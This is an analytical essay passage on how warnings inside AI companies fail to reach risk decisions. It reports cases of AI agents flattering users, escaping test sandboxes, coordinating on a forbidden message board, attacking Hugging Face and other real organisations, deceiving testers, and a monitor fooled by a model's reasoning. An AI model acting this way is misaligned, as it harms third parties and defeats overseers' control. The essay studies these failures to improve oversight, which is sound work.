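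Automated tests of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test before release measured it. Managers therefore had to choose between favourable test results and the testers' vague unease, and they released the update.

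The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Because the A/B test also measured users' approval, a flattering model would be expected to pass it.

Suppose 5 percent of updates are badly sycophantic. Users like 95 percent of those and 90 percent of the others. Testers say that something feels off about 60 percent of the sycophantic updates and 10 percent of the others. A good A/B result alone hardly changes the chance that an update is sycophantic, which rises from 5 to 5.3 percent. If a tester has also said that it feels off, the chance is

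(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 25 percent

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that users' and testers' reactions are independent within each kind of update. The tester's remark counts for more than the A/B test because users would have liked the update whether it was good or bad. But that holds only if testers rarely make such remarks about good updates. If they made them about half of all good updates, the chance that this update was bad would be only about 6 percent. OpenAI has not published how often they do.

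The testers' remark fails the first test for an unknown known, because nobody stated a hazard that an analyst could have entered in the risk analysis. It was a concern that stopped at the fifth step, when managers heard it and overrode it. Sycophancy in general passes all three tests, because staff had discussed it, the people who designed the release checks worked for the same company, and the checks left it out. It is a strict case that stopped at the fourth step.

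OpenAI's promise to test for flattery before a release addresses the fourth step. The company also committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signs of behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. The second promise is harder for outsiders to check, because a release that managers quietly postpone leaves no public trace.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

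In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

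OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives dates for what its staff knew:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
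- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They repaired it over the next two days.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents had a new message board by the following day, and they attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.
- On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
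- On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The news had evidently not reached them from the team that saw the board in May, but OpenAI does not say whether that team told anyone. The May observation therefore stopped at either the second or the third step. Responders investigated the June alert and decided to let the test run, so for that decision the alert stopped at the fifth step. For the decision to resume testing on July 7, it stopped at the third, because the people in charge did not have the on-call staff's findings from ten days earlier.

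By July 7, the hazard of agents communicating and getting out of their test environment was an unknown known in the strict sense. People at OpenAI had recently learned of it, and it concerned the service that had just failed. There is no public evidence that anyone there predicted the further step of agents attacking another company, but the leaders had a general reason to ask whether it could happen. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. OpenAI was one of the four developers that had contributed information to the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

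OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response "with the benefit of hindsight". Such signals are easier to recognize afterward. OpenAI also hasn't published how many other alerts its staff dealt with that spring, so it's unclear whether the June alert was one of a few or one of thousands. Even so, it would have taken little effort on July 5 to look up earlier alerts about the same service.

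On June 27 the responders confirmed what the agents were doing, and the test still went on. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity when its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's rules did until the eve of Challenger's launch. The rule will also stop work over many false alarms, and researchers waiting for results may press for exceptions.

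OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI had studied this incident to improve the monitors it used to review old records, and a system with the same improvements should recognize it. Also, a different tool did raise an alert in June, and it did not help.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI set the scope of their review, which excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as July 7 to 13. METR gives June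 26 as the formal start, but almost everything it read dated from July 7 or later. More may come out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Staff began the search on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each one, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to the systems of a real organization. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because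 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

Anthropic initially dated the earliest of these incidents to April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed, according to a later Anthropic assessment. A transcript is a full record of what a model wrote and did, so Anthropic had held evidence of that break-in for about seven months. Two of the organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either.

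These records are an odd fit for the definition of an unknown known, which requires that a person or record stated the hazard, because here the only statement was in a model's own output. In all four runs in which the model attacked one of the companies, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. That should pass the first test, because the statement is dated and anybody who opened the file could have read it. The records clearly pass the third test, because the model testing relied on the assumption that there was no internet access.

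The second test, whether the analysts could have reached the statement, is less clear. Nobody could have found it by reading everything, because ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs would take about 23,500 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. But Anthropic found three incidents within a day once it searched with software, and it acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. They could also have checked whether the internet was really closed, even without suspecting the model. The breaches therefore count as a strict case that stopped at the first step. Similarly, NASA had pictures of two foam losses that nobody noticed until the Columbia investigation.

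Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. When Anthropic tried out new monitoring software on the old transcripts, one kind missed the incident that worried the company most, because it relied on the model's reasoning and concluded that the environment was simulated. NASA's senior reviewers had a similar problem when they could judge a booster only from the project group's own analysis.

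Anthropic's staff made the same mistake at first. In July they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the model had written that it was in a simulation. In the later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that the targets were real, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

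Anthropic had published milder examples of both in its system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models. One model had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and another had searched for users' credentials. So there is also a broad case, in which the tendency was recorded but its possible consequences were underestimated. This case is weak because the earlier behaviour was much less serious. No test before release had put a model in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

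A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office complains that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair for the period before July, because the search began only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic has since added monitoring that runs during the tests. It has also given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. That access could help show whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed something earlier.

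### Findings that changed a decision

Some findings get through all five steps. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. The decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, however, when OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny, so it doesn't show that the same result would have stopped a release a year earlier.

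Findings from outside testers can also reach the public. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, when it released a later version. It is hard to tell whether the advice changed anything, because an early version usually gets more training anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

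An internal discovery can also lead a company to revise its written risk analysis. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which rate the main ways its models could cause a catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 14, 2026 report that filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, though the rating stayed no higher than "low".

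It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed the gap in the filters. If an engineer had mentioned it in 2025, it was a strict case of an unknown known for the earlier ratings, which assumed that the filters were working. It was a fault but not an unknown known if nobody had noticed it.

### Who may speak, and about what

Nobody in the cases so far is known to have kept quiet out of fear, although public debate about warnings inside AI companies has mostly been about people who felt they could not speak up.

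In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to take back shares and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

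The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

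California's SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. It would not have covered a GPT-4o tester's concern that the model felt off, because a flattering chatbot falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

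The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employer with an internal channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, also accepts reports directly. The directive protects people who report breaches of the rules, so it may not protect someone who reports a new hazard that the rules do not mention.

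Companies also have their own channels for raising concerns. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns includes a hotline for anonymous reports. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and the company had to tell its board about serious ones. Anthropic also promised that agreements with departing staff would not stop them from raising safety concerns. A channel for reporting breaches works well when somebody skips a required test, but less well when every required test has been done and an employee thinks the tests miss something, as they missed sycophancy.

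Judging from the public record, these protections would have helped little in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's responders in June reported what they found and thought the test could continue, and at Anthropic nobody had read the transcripts. But companies wrote most of that record, and an employee who kept quiet would not appear in it, so these cases can't show that employees rarely stay silent out of fear.

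Whether a concern affects the risk analysis also depends on how specific it is. The Right to Warn letter cites dangers that range from misinformation to human extinction. Such a warning may be right, and it may deserve a response from governments, but a risk analyst can't quickly check it or connect it with a particular model. The observation that an agent is using an unauthorized message board is easier to check because it concerns a particular system. Jan Leike, who had led a team at OpenAI working on the control of future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The first statement is a general judgement, but the company could have checked the second against its own records. Staff with a general worry will have more effect on a risk analysis if they attach a claim that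 can be checked, and analysts should ask them for one before dismissing the worry.

### Writing disagreement into the record

Some developers now plan to justify their models with safety cases, which could also record who disagreed and why. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that reviewers read a safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the same system is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that engineers originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason to be careful with the format, but objections still need to be written down. Defeaters, which are recorded doubts that each require an answer, would keep the objections in the safety case itself.

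Feakins and colleagues' larger criticism is that safety cases for advanced AI usually address whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas in aviation or nuclear power the argument begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in 2026. A safety case limited to releases would not have covered that model, and the team that saw the message board in May would have had no document in which to record an objection. Research on AI risk management has a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues left recording, reporting and monitoring out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

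METR has proposed that developers log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaves, and that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the investigators would try to establish what happened and which part of the training caused it. They would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A log would help with the fourth step. The investigators should also ask when an employee first saw the problem, whom that person told, and what information the people who approved the next test had. OpenAI's two reports provide some of this information for the Hugging Face attack, but no outsider has checked it.

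| Case | What somebody knew or had on record | Where it stopped | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy in general | Staff had discussed it; no release test measured it | Fourth step | Strict |
| GPT-4o: testers' unease | The update "felt" slightly off | Fifth step | A concern, too vague to be an unknown known |
| OpenAI: agents seen in May 2026 | A message board and forbidden internet access | Second or third step; the record is too thin to tell | Strict |
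| OpenAI: alert of June 27 | Responders traced it to a hacking test | Fifth step that day; third step when tests resumed on July 7 | Broad, then strict |
| Anthropic: four breaches, from January 2026 | Transcripts that nobody had read | First step | Strict |
| Anthropic: reckless behaviour | Milder examples in system cards | Fifth step | Broad, but weak |
| Anthropic: filters off for contractors | Unclear whether anybody had noticed | Too little published to judge | Unclear |
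| Claude Opus 4: Apollo's advice | An early version deceived its testers | Reached Anthropic and the public; its effect is uncertain | Counter-case |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found that it exceeded its authority | Passed all five steps | Counter-case |
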